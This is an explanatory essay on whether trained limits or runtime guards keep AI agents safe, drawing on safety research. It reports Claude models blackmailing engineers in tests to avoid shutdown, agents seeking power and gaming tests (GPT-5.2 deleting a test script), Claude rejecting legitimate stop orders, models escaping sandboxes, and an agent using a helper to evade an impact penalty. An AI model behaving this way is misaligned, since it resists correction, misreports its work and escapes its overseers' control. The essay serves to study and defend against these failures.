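The strongest argument for trained limits comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude 4 models from blackmailing engineers, which they sometimes did in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, while the tests put the model in charge of an email account.

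When safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model may fall back on what it learned from general text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. Some of the model's caution apparently depended on the name, much as the CoinRun agent's success depended on the coin being at the end of the level.

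The researchers tried several sets of training examples on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Size, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios much like the tests, where the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, where the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
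| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising a user on an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on 3 million tokens of advice conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the tests. In the advice conversations, a person faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, whereas in the tests Claude faces the dilemma itself and can act. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour.

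Training on scenarios like the tests did not improve results on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because the tests stop revealing a problem that mostly remains. They saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

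The explanations seem to matter more than the good behaviour itself. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer in the advice conversations to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, barely lower than with no added training.

More varied training data also helped. In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of the training conversations, and the model's behaviour in the tests improved faster, even though the tools were never useful for the request. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

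Two other papers also found that the effects of training carried over to new conditions. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded OpenAI models for beneficial traits in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside their training, and the gains persisted when people tried to undermine them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on larger models.

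Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an overall judgement, not the result of one experiment. But Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside Claude, also investigates incidents where Claude misbehaved, so it sees cases that a fixed set of tests would miss.

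These findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that the obvious approach, training on examples close to the problem, carried over badly to other conditions, while a less obvious one carried over well. They say that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and that a score of zero on their tests doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere. A trained limit can therefore hold when conditions change, but a developer can't predict whether it will from the agent's behavior in situations like those in training.

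### What a guard's rule refers to

A runtime guard's rule stays the same when conditions differ from training, but whether it still works depends on the information needed to apply it.

#### Amounts the guard counts itself

A $16,000 spending cap still holds when the assistant moves from ordering office supplies to ordering chemicals for a factory, as in the earlier example, because enforcing it requires only a running total. New suppliers, new staff and requests in Portuguese make no difference, provided that every payment goes through the system that keeps the total. A trained habit of spending cautiously may not carry over, since the assistant may have learned it entirely from orders for paper and toner.

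The cap may still be too low for the factory. If a normal delivery of solvent costs $20,000, the assistant can't order one, and the company will have to raise the cap or approve each delivery by hand. A change in conditions can make this kind of guard inconvenient, but it doesn't let the assistant spend more than the cap.

#### Fixed rules that act on the world

The diabetes study also tried a simpler shield, based on some insulin pumps that stop delivery when glucose gets low. It overrode the policy whenever glucose or active insulin crossed a fixed threshold. Each threshold, such as 70 mg/dL for glucose, means the same thing for every patient.

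Yet this shield often left patients worse off than no shield. When glucose was high, it gave a large dose of insulin, which could push glucose too low. It then recommended food, which pushed glucose back up, and the cycle repeated. The rule detected high glucose correctly, but it contained no information about how the particular patient would respond to its remedy.

A guard on payments avoids this problem because it only has to stop the payment. Where doing nothing is safe, a fixed rule can work in conditions that nobody foresaw. A guard that has to dose a patient or steer a car must also predict the effects of its own actions.

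#### Forecasts of what an action will do

Many shields depend on a model of the environment, and a change in the environment can make that model wrong, as rain did in the example of the car and the wall.

Kwon and colleagues (2025) built an adaptive shield, which updates its model as it runs. They tested it on simulated robots that had to reach targets, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles while avoiding hazards. Gravity, friction, damping, mass and inertia varied between episodes, and the robots couldn't observe them directly. In training, each value came from between 0.3 and 1.7. In testing, they used only values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added more obstacles.

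The shield predicts the robot's next state as a weighted sum of patterns it learned beforehand, and keeps adjusting the weights to fit what has just happened. It then gives each possible action a score:

score = predicted safety margin − 2LΓ

The predicted margin could be the distance to the nearest hazard. L is the most the margin can change per unit of change in the state. Γ is an error allowance that the shield keeps resetting so that about 98% of its prediction errors should fall within it. The shield allows only actions with a positive score. If there are none, it allows the highest-scoring action.

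Suppose the predicted margin is 0.5, L is 1 and Γ is 0.1. The score is 0.3, so the shield allows the action. If the floor becomes slippery, the robot no longer ends up where the shield predicted, and Γ might grow to 0.3. The same action would then score −0.1, and the shield would reject it. The shield becomes more cautious because its predictions have been wrong, even before it has learned how the floor has changed.

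The researchers also prove a bound on how often the robot can do something unsafe:

share of unsafe steps ≤ δ + ε(1 − δ)

Here δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds the allowance, which was 2% in the experiments, and ε is the remaining risk that the shield fails to select a safe action. If a safe action is always available, ε can be 0 and the bound is 2%, or 20 steps in a 1,000-step episode. If ε is 10%, the bound rises to 11.8%. Guaranteeing that ε is 0 would require complete knowledge of the environment.

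In the new conditions, combining this shield with a policy trained to avoid unsafe actions gave the best overall balance of safety and reward. Most of the purely trained methods had erratic results, even though the researchers gave them the true values of gravity, friction and the other parameters. Two of them, CPO and Saute RL, kept violations rare but earned much less reward. The combined method made each episode take 5% to 45% longer to run.

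The shield learned its basic patterns from 1,000 episodes driven by one trained policy, and it can adapt only by blending those patterns in new proportions. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if people trust the bound in extreme conditions that these episodes barely covered.

The forecasting shield in the diabetes study has a similar weakness. It rejects doses with a forecast below 80 mg/dL, and the danger starts at 70, so it can tolerate a forecast that is up to 10 too high. If it forecasts a low of 82 and the forecast is 8 too high, the patient reaches a safe 74, but if the forecast is 15 too high, the patient reaches 67 because the shield allowed a harmful dose. The researchers name acute stress and unreported meals as events that could make the forecasts unreliable.

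Both shields improved safety because they measured current conditions and responded to them. Being outside the policy was not enough, since the fixed-threshold shield was also outside it and often made things worse. An agent's policy can also use such measurements. In the robot experiments, the policy received the same continually updated description of the environment as the shield.

#### The opinion of another model

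A learned judge has its own training distribution. A filter trained on English conversations to recognize dangerous requests may miss them in Portuguese or in a tool's output.

Anthropic ran into this problem while developing the training examples described above. To select transcripts in which the AI behaved well, the researchers tried using the preference model, which scores Claude's answers during reinforcement learning. The examples it selected reduced misbehaviour even less than those selected by a language model prompted to look for the specific failure. The researchers believe that the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at identifying good behaviour in these scenarios.

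The preference model selected training data here rather than guarding a deployed agent, but a guard built from it would presumably have had the same blind spot. If a company trains its agent and its guard on similar material, both are likely to fail in the same unfamiliar situations, which is when the company most needs the guard.

### Harms that the rule doesn't mention

A guard can apply its rule perfectly in new conditions and still let through a kind of harm the rule wasn't written to prevent. For an AI office assistant that buys only stationery, a spending cap is a reasonable limit on damage, because the worst outcome is wasted money. If the same assistant buys supplies for a factory, the amount spent is a much weaker guide to the possible harm, since a $40 order for the wrong solvent could start a fire while staying far below the cap.

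Something similar happened to three of the policies in the diabetes study. For type 2 patients without a pump, the forecasting shield increased time in range by 0.7 to 4.5 points under PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag. But a standard measure of glucose variability also rose, by 4.4 to 5.5 points. Wider swings in glucose contribute to complications even when time in range is good. The shield checked each forecast against an upper and a lower threshold and did not penalize swings between them.

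The rules that work most reliably in new conditions tend to be about simple quantities, such as dollars or network connections, which are only loosely related to harm. A rule about harm itself, such as "don't order anything dangerous", would cover the solvent. But a person or system must decide what counts as dangerous at a chemical factory, and a judge that learned from stationery orders might get it wrong.

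A rule that checks one action at a time can also miss a sequence of acceptable-looking steps that leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. This gap matters more as agents work for longer. OpenAI found it during the trial of its long-running model, where its older controls had checked only whether each action was allowed.

OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews everything the model has done so far in a session and can pause the work to ask the user to look more closely. The company then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. Because OpenAI chose these situations from failures it had already seen, the replay provides little evidence of how the monitor would handle a new kind of failure.

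## Which limits hold as systems grow more capable

In the diabetes and robot studies, conditions changed while the agent stayed the same. Companies also replace their agents with more capable ones, and there is an argument that only trained limits can survive this:

1. A guard blocks something the agent is trying to do.
2. A more capable agent finds gaps in a fixed guard faster than people can close them.
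3. A trained limit removes the attempt, so the agent never looks for gaps.
4. Therefore only trained limits last.

The newer office assistant fits this argument well. It used a spreadsheet macro to read a payroll folder that its predecessor couldn't open. If training had taught it to stop at a locked folder, it wouldn't have mattered how many other ways in there were.

### How often agents work against their limits

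Many guards block things the agent isn't trying to do. If an assistant types an extra zero on an invoice, a payment cap stops the mistake, and the assistant isn't trying to get around the cap. More capable assistants should make fewer such mistakes, so guarding against them gets easier.

The argument depends on agents having goals that conflict with their guards. Turner's theoretical reason to expect such agents is instrumental convergence, meaning that most goals are easier to achieve with more power and resources. Suppose an agent will end up in one of four states, one of which is being switched off. If the reward for each state is random, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent does better by staying on under three-quarters of the possible reward functions. With 99 states besides being switched off, the share is 99%. Turner proves more general versions of this for agents that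 act optimally, then extends them to many other ways of making decisions. The tendency also gets stronger as more power is at stake.

These theorems count possible goals, though. Developers don't pick goals at random, and a language model doesn't work out the best plan for a single goal, so we can't use the count to estimate how often real models seek power.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tried to measure power seeking in language models. They put each of seven models in charge of a sandboxed Linux computer and gave it a series of ten jobs, such as setting up remote logins or creating an account that could only read log files. Every job could be done without extra power, but taking some might have been useful. For example, a model setting up remote logins could add its own key and keep permanent access. The researchers counted a model as seeking power if it acquired resources,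 evaded oversight or resisted being stopped beyond what the job required.

Each model went through the series ten times in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. In two conditions, the instructions threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. In two, the instructions warned that reviewers would look for shortcuts. A language model judged the results and flagged 51 tasks. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of these, or 1.4% of all tasks.

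| Model | Power-seeking, corrected | Gaming the tests | Resisting a stop order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.022 | 0.713 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.027 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.089 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.084 | 0.340 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.018 | 0.295 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | 0.005 | 0 |

(The last two columns are average scores from the judge, and neither counts towards power-seeking.)

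Power-seeking didn't simply rise with ability. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, between 75% and 81% depending on the condition, and had a power-seeking rate of about 1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but Azarm and colleagues attributed much of this to confusion. Its instructions included the names of later jobs, and it started on them without being asked. The threat of termination didn't increase power-seeking. The judge flagged 7 tasks when the threat was the only addition to the instructions and 14 without the threat, although these numbers are too small to mean much.

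Task difficulty mattered more. The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. This is concerning for more capable agents, because companies will give them harder work.

The results on gaming the tests are probably more useful for judging the argument. After failing for 15 turns to set up a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the script that tested it. Grok 4 Fast usually gave up after four or five turns and completed at most 43% of its tasks, but none of its 1,576 commands touched the test files. Azarm and colleagues conclude that gaming takes ability, pressure to succeed and an unwillingness to accept failure. An agent with all three could look for gaps in a guard just because the guard blocks an ordinary task.

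Some models also resisted a legitimate order to stop. The instructions gave each model a code word, and partway through a run the researchers sent a security alert with that code, telling the model to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts. It reasoned that an attacker might have stolen the code, because the alert had arrived as a user's message. Such caution is sensible in many situations because it helps a model resist manipulation, but here it made Claude harder to stop, since the researchers had no other way to send it an alert mid-conversation.

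The study is limited because no task lasted more than 25 turns, the researchers checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had passed, and the companies have since released more capable models. The judge can detect blatant cases, since in a separate test it flagged all 40 runs in which the researchers had told a model to seek power. Attempts to gain power seem to be rare overall, but they could still do harm. At a rate of 1.4%, an agent that does 10,000 tasks a day would make about 140 attempts a day.

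### Whether guards fall behind

A guard can have an excellent record with one model and fail with the next. Suppose a sandbox has one flaw, and an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it on each task that gives it a reason to look. Over 300 such tasks, the chance that it finds the flaw is about 3%. If a new model has a 1 in 100 chance per task, its chance over 300 tasks is about 95%, even though the sandbox hasn't changed.

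In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had got past their isolation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The main lesson OpenAI drew was that security and safety must keep pace with capabilities. OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test, so the incident doesn't show how the full set would have performed.

Guards can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the agent's ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error connected the test to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and later found the fourth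 in transcripts that search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

People disagree about what failed in these cases. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that the AI safety community has largely seen a crisis of alignment, and they look for a middle ground between the AI safety and cybersecurity communities. The incidents seem to count against both kinds of limit, because the isolation failed or was missing and training had not stopped the models from going where they shouldn't. However, the incidents occurred in tests of hacking ability for which the developers had reduced the models' usual refusals, so they are weak evidence about what training can achieve.

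#### Rebuilding the guard

Guards may not fall behind if a company rebuilds them for each new model and uses that model to look for flaws before release. In the sandbox example, if the new model examined the sandbox 500 times, with the same 1 in 100 chance of finding the flaw each time, it would have a more than 99% chance of finding it at least once. This works only if the model reports what it finds and the company fixes it.

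Trained limits need the same kind of renewal. A new model has new weights, so its developer has to train the limit into it again and test whether it worked.

Companies in a hurry may not want to take the time to rebuild. OpenAI said that its stricter controls after the July incident slowed its research. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety.

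#### Limits that don't depend on out-thinking the agent

A learned judge has to recognize a harmful action even when the agent cleverly disguises it, which gets harder as agents improve. Withholding a random password is different because a more intelligent agent is no better at guessing it. If the payroll server accepts only a random 128-bit key and the assistant doesn't have it, the assistant has to guess among 2¹²⁸ possibilities. Trying them all would take about ten trillion years, even at a billion billion guesses a second.

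A more capable system may be much better at avoiding the need to guess, though. It could find a flaw in the server's software or persuade an employee to send it the file. Similarly, the arithmetic behind a spending cap holds for any agent, but the program that does it might have a bug. A strict limit therefore depends on the quality of the software that enforces it and on the people who can make exceptions.

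AI is now helping to verify software. In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, and a second program checks the proof. Writing these proofs used to take too long for most purposes. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found. For example, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

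People can accept such a proof without trusting Claude, because the checker would reject a faulty one. They still have to confirm that the proven property is the one they need, and the proof covers only the code. It would not have helped in Anthropic's four incidents, where someone had set up the test incorrectly. Still, such proofs weaken the claim that capability gains favour the agent over the guard, since the people who build guards can use the same gains.

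### The proof that a superintelligence can't be contained

A mathematical result from 2021 appears to rule out guards for the most capable systems altogether. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues consider a perfect checker, which could read any program and its input and always say correctly whether running it would harm people. They prove that no such checker can exist. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

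1. Suppose that someone has built the checker.
2. Take any calculation that is harmless in itself, and write a new program that runs this calculation and then, if it ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program is harmful if the calculation finishes, and harmless if it runs forever.
4. By checking the new program, the checker would therefore reveal whether the calculation ever finishes.
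5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer that question correctly for every calculation, so the checker can't exist.

A superintelligence could in principle run any program, so a guard that had to predict correctly whether each of the superintelligence's plans was harmful would face this problem.

A guard can still be useful if it misjudges some programs. The proof rules out a checker that never allows a harmful program and never blocks a harmless one. A guard can avoid allowing harmful programs if it also blocks some harmless ones. The simplest way is to block everything, but it could instead allow only programs that come with a proof of safety. Some harmless programs would have no proof, so the agent couldn't run them.

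A guard can also check a property that is easier to decide. No method can determine for every program whether it will ever finish, but anyone can find out whether a program finishes within a million steps by running it for that long. Similarly, a token bucket only has to count actions. A company verifying one payment system needs a proof about that system, not a method that works for every program.

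The result also applies to trained limits. An agent that can write and run code can run any program, so no general method can certify that training has made every such agent harmless. The theorem therefore gives no more reason to give up on guards than to give up on checking whether training worked.

The theorem leaves open how useful an agent can be behind a very restrictive guard. Even a system that can only answer questions can influence the people who read its answers. The guard has to let something through for the agent to be useful, and a superintelligent agent might do a lot with it.

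### Whether training removes the attempt

Training can remove an attempt only if the training signal penalizes it. An impact penalty, for example, relies on a measure of impact, and training favours whatever behaviour scores best on that measure. If the measure has a gap, a stronger training process is more likely to produce behaviour that exploits it. The limit then depends on whether the measure holds up against the training process, rather than on whether a guard holds up against the agent.

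In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a language model is optimized too far against an imperfect score. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large scoring model to stand in for people's true preferences. They trained smaller scoring models as imperfect copies of it, then optimized language models to score well on a copy. As optimization continued, the copy's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

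For one method, in which the language model writes many answers and keeps the one that the copy likes best, the true score followed a simple formula:

true score = d(α − βd)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the optimization has moved the model from its starting behaviour, and α and β depend on the copy. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.1 for β, the true score rises to 2.5 when d is 5, drops to 1.6 when d is 8, and reaches 0 when d is 10. By then the optimization's benefit is gone, even though the copy's score is at its highest.

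In this experiment, copies that were larger or trained on more data withstood more optimization before the true score fell. Penalizing distance from a reference policy gave no better trade-off than stopping training early. A language model with five times as many parameters as another didn't exploit the copy any more than the smaller one did when both had moved the same distance from the reference policy.

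Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) that more capable agents often earned a higher measured reward while doing worse at the real task. In one traffic simulation, the measured reward was the average speed of the cars. Agents with larger neural networks learned to stop cars from joining the highway, which kept the highway fast and left the other cars waiting.

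Neither experiment used an impact penalty, but impact penalties seem open to the same problem. Lindner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by arguing that an agent that predicts very accurately needs an equally intelligent penalty. Making the agent worse at prediction is not a solution, because it has to predict the effects of its actions to avoid side effects. If they are right, developers have to keep improving the penalty as agents become more capable, much as they have to keep improving a guard.

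### The helper that the penalty doesn't count

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is an impact measure that penalizes changes in how well an agent could achieve a set of auxiliary goals. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) objects that the agent could build a second agent, and the penalty would not directly account for what that second agent could achieve.

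The example is a gridworld with two buttons. The agent earns its reward when a robot presses the blue button, and the parts of another robot lie nearby. The only auxiliary goal is to press the red button, which is eight moves away. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's ability to achieve this goal is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. If the agent were one move from the red button, its ability would be 0.9, and the penalty would include the difference.

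Under the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, the agent can escape the penalty as follows:

1. It assembles the helper without legs. The agent's fastest way to press the red button is still to walk there itself, so its ability remains 0.43 and there is no penalty.
2. It programs the helper to stand still for two turns and then do whatever the agent would like done.
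3. It attaches the legs and switches the helper on. The helper can't help or hinder the agent during those two turns, so the agent's ability still hasn't changed.
4. From then on, the agent does nothing. The penalty compares doing nothing with doing nothing, so it is always zero, and the helper can act without any limit.

*Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* adds that a powerful helper has many ways to hold the first agent's abilities steady, which also keeps the penalty low. For instance, if the agent was about to become too capable, the helper could obstruct it.

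Simulating further ahead closes part of the gap. If the penalty simulates a future in which the agent stays idle, that future is the same as the real one, so the helper can't behave well only in the simulation. The penalty then works much like the ordinary inaction baseline, which compares the world with one where the agent never acted.

That baseline restrains the helper a little more. Suppose the short route to the blue button passes close to the red one. If the agent took this route, it would be penalized because its ability to press the red button would rise. The helper can take the route without triggering the penalty, as long as it doesn't follow the agent's orders. If the agent could make it press the red button by shouting "go south!", the helper's position would count towards the agent's ability to press that button. To escape the penalty, the agent therefore has to give up some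 control over the helper.

The helper also can't press the red button, because the agent could then achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting. So the penalty still keeps the pair from doing something, but it was meant to keep the agent from gaining the ability to do it. This defeats most of the penalty's purpose, which was to limit the agent's power.

Armstrong points out that the agent doesn't need a helper. AUP measures what the agent could do later, so the agent can lower its penalty by limiting its own later actions. If it fixed its legs so that it couldn't turn while walking, it could go straight past the red button without being "able" to press it. Similarly, an office assistant might put every password it finds into a program that acts in its interests but never accepts its instructions.

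Penalties on lost ability are more robust. If the agent gave its own legs to the helper, it could no longer reach the red button, and the penalty would count that loss. Armstrong therefore thinks the objection is a much bigger problem for AUP than for relative reachability, which counts only losses. However, AUP's penalty on gains is the part that protected the off switch in the early gridworld tests.

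#### The replies

One reader suggested removing the comparison with doing nothing, so that the penalty would depend only on how well the agent could achieve the auxiliary goals. But the same reader noticed that this would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming good at those goals, because the penalty doesn't distinguish between a helper and a human being. The reader concluded that robust measures would need to include details of the particular environment, much as people consider a child's age when deciding who is responsible for a broken vase.

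Turner countered that simple measures already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was a distraction. The SafeLife results support the first point, but they don't test the objection, because the SafeLife agents were small networks that could hardly have designed a helper.

Another proposal was to compare the world after each action with the world just before it. Armstrong answered that this wouldn't stop the agent from building a helper and would distort any goal whose value changes with time.

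Armstrong worked out the loophole by hand, in a world with one auxiliary goal. With many goals, the helper would have to satisfy many more conditions at once. Armstrong responds that a highly intelligent agent could meet conditions that a simple one couldn't. The helper would also only have to make the penalty smaller than it would have been without a helper, since almost any useful action would incur some penalty. The objection shows that an agent could score perfectly on AUP while gaining a lot of power, though it doesn't show that training would produce such an agent.

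#### Training that isn't based on a measure of impact

Developers can also try to teach caution without measuring impact, as Anthropic did when it trained Claude on ethical advice and explanations of its values. If this works, the limit becomes more reliable as the agent grows more capable, because an agent committed to avoiding harm can avoid it more reliably when it is better at predicting the effects of its actions. This is the most convincing argument for trained limits, since runtime guards don't improve automatically when the agent does.

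Companies test their models on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game the benchmarks. An agent that behaves well only when it expects a test could get the same score as one that behaves well regardless, and a more capable agent would probably be better at spotting the test.

### What keeps the risk low today

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

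METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

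Anthropic seems more confident that its models are not severely misaligned than that it could stop one that was. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the company considers it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown, but only "somewhat likely" that something would prevent a catastrophe if they did.

No one designed limited capability as a limit, and it gets weaker with every new model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied on it in part a year earlier. By November 2026 there were signs it might not last much longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe by automating AI research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

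Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Anthropic lists possible sudden changes with scale as one limitation of its report. A company that relies on its models being too weak to cause a catastrophe may therefore learn too late that this has changed.

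## Using both together

A company can combine training and guards in several ways. It can train an agent with a filter already running, in the hope that the agent learns to avoid what the filter would block. It can take a penalty designed for training and apply it while the agent works. Or it can use both kinds of limit and hope that one catches what the other misses.

### Training behind a filter

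An agent that trains behind a filter never experiences the harm the filter prevents, so it may not learn to avoid that harm. Suppose an agent starts by valuing every move at 0. It tries turning left, which leads to a slow route, and learns to value that move at −5. Going straight would cause a crash, but the filter always blocks it, so its value stays at 0. If someone then removes the filter, the agent goes straight.

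*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* measured this kind of dependence in its game with two competing snakes. The researchers trained four agents that earned a large reward for winning, including by cutting off the other snake. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

| How the agent trained | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
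| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked moves | 776 | 919 |
| Looser shield, penalty for blocked moves | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, how the agents had been trained made little difference, and none of them lost through a collision. When it was turned off, the agent trained without a shield won 172 more games than the one trained behind an ordinary shield. Penalties for blocked moves closed less than half of that gap, even though each blocked move was penalized as heavily as losing a game. The researchers conclude that an agent trained behind a shield still needs one after training.

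#### Penalizing corrections

A penalty may work better if it depends on how far the filter had to change the action. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tried this with a simulated drone that had to follow a figure-eight. The permitted area was slightly smaller than the figure, so a drone that followed the path exactly would break the limits. At each step, the drone's reward was

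reward for staying near the path − w · (size of the correction)²

where w is the penalty's weight. If the filter changes an action by 0.2, the drone loses 0.04 at a weight of 1 and 0.4 at a weight of 10. The most it can earn in one step is 1.

The researchers also used the filter to make sure every training flight started from a safe position. The table shows average scores out of 250.

| How the drone trained | Score, filter on | Score, filter off |
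|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, 0.1 off for each step outside the limits | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a light penalty, the drones had the best scores behind the filter but could hardly fly without it. With a penalty weight of 10, they no longer depended on the filter to fly, and their filtered score was less than 2% below the best. Every group of drones still broke the limits with the filter off, though less often under heavier penalties. A drone that can do its task without the filter may therefore still need it to stay safe, and a test that measures only task performance would miss this.

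Training behind the filter had other benefits. The drones broke the limits in about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 67% to 83% for drones that trained without it. They also flew more smoothly behind the filter than drones trained with neither a filter nor a penalty for breaking the limits, which tended to push against the filter repeatedly. On a real drone, the best filter-trained controller scored 20% higher than one trained with neither, but only 1.5% higher than one trained with a penalty.

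#### Fading the filter out

A developer who plans to remove a filter can do so gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* describes agents trained on six small grid tasks in which they couldn't see everything around them. Some agents lost their shield all at once after 1,000 episodes, while for others the probability that the shield applied fell slowly from 1 to 0. When the probability is 0.9, one unsafe choice in ten goes through, so the agent sees what such choices lead to while the shield still stops most of them.

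The table shows safety violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six tasks.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Gradual removal almost eliminated the problem here. Even agents that lost their shield all at once did better than agents that had never had one, the opposite of the result with the snakes. This is probably because these tasks rarely gave a reward, so an agent without a shield had little to learn from. In one task, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it survived and reached the goal after about 47. The snake agents earned points for every apple, so they could learn well without a shield.

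Fading out a filter teaches an agent caution by letting some harm happen. Twenty-seven crashes in a simulator do no real damage, but a company wouldn't want its office assistant to learn about payments by sending 27 bad ones. The method suits agents that can train in a realistic simulation, but five violations may still be too many if any one could be disastrous.

### When a filter costs nothing

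Many researchers have assumed that training behind a filter must also leave an agent worse at its task, because the agent can't explore freely. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this isn't always so. Their theorem relies on the safe set, the situations from which an agent can avoid failure forever, and makes these main assumptions:

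- The filter replaces every action that could take the agent out of the safe set, and leaves every other action alone.
- The filter, the environment and the reward rule stay the same over time, and rewards have a maximum size.
- Every training episode starts inside the safe set.

Under these conditions, the agent never leaves the safe set during training, and any learning algorithm that would normally settle on a good policy still does so. If that policy scores within a small amount ε of the best possible score in the filtered world, the policy and filter together score within ε of the best any safe policy could achieve.

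The last result holds because the filtered agent can behave in all the ways that a safe agent can and in no others. The filter never alters the behaviour of a policy that is already safe, and it makes an unsafe policy behave like some safe one. The best available score is therefore the same for both agents.

The theorem compares the agent with the best safe policy, not with an unrestricted agent. In the earlier example, policy A earned 10 at a cost of 4 and policy B earned 6 at no cost. If a perfect filter rules out A, the agent earns 6, and the theorem guarantees only that it won't earn less.

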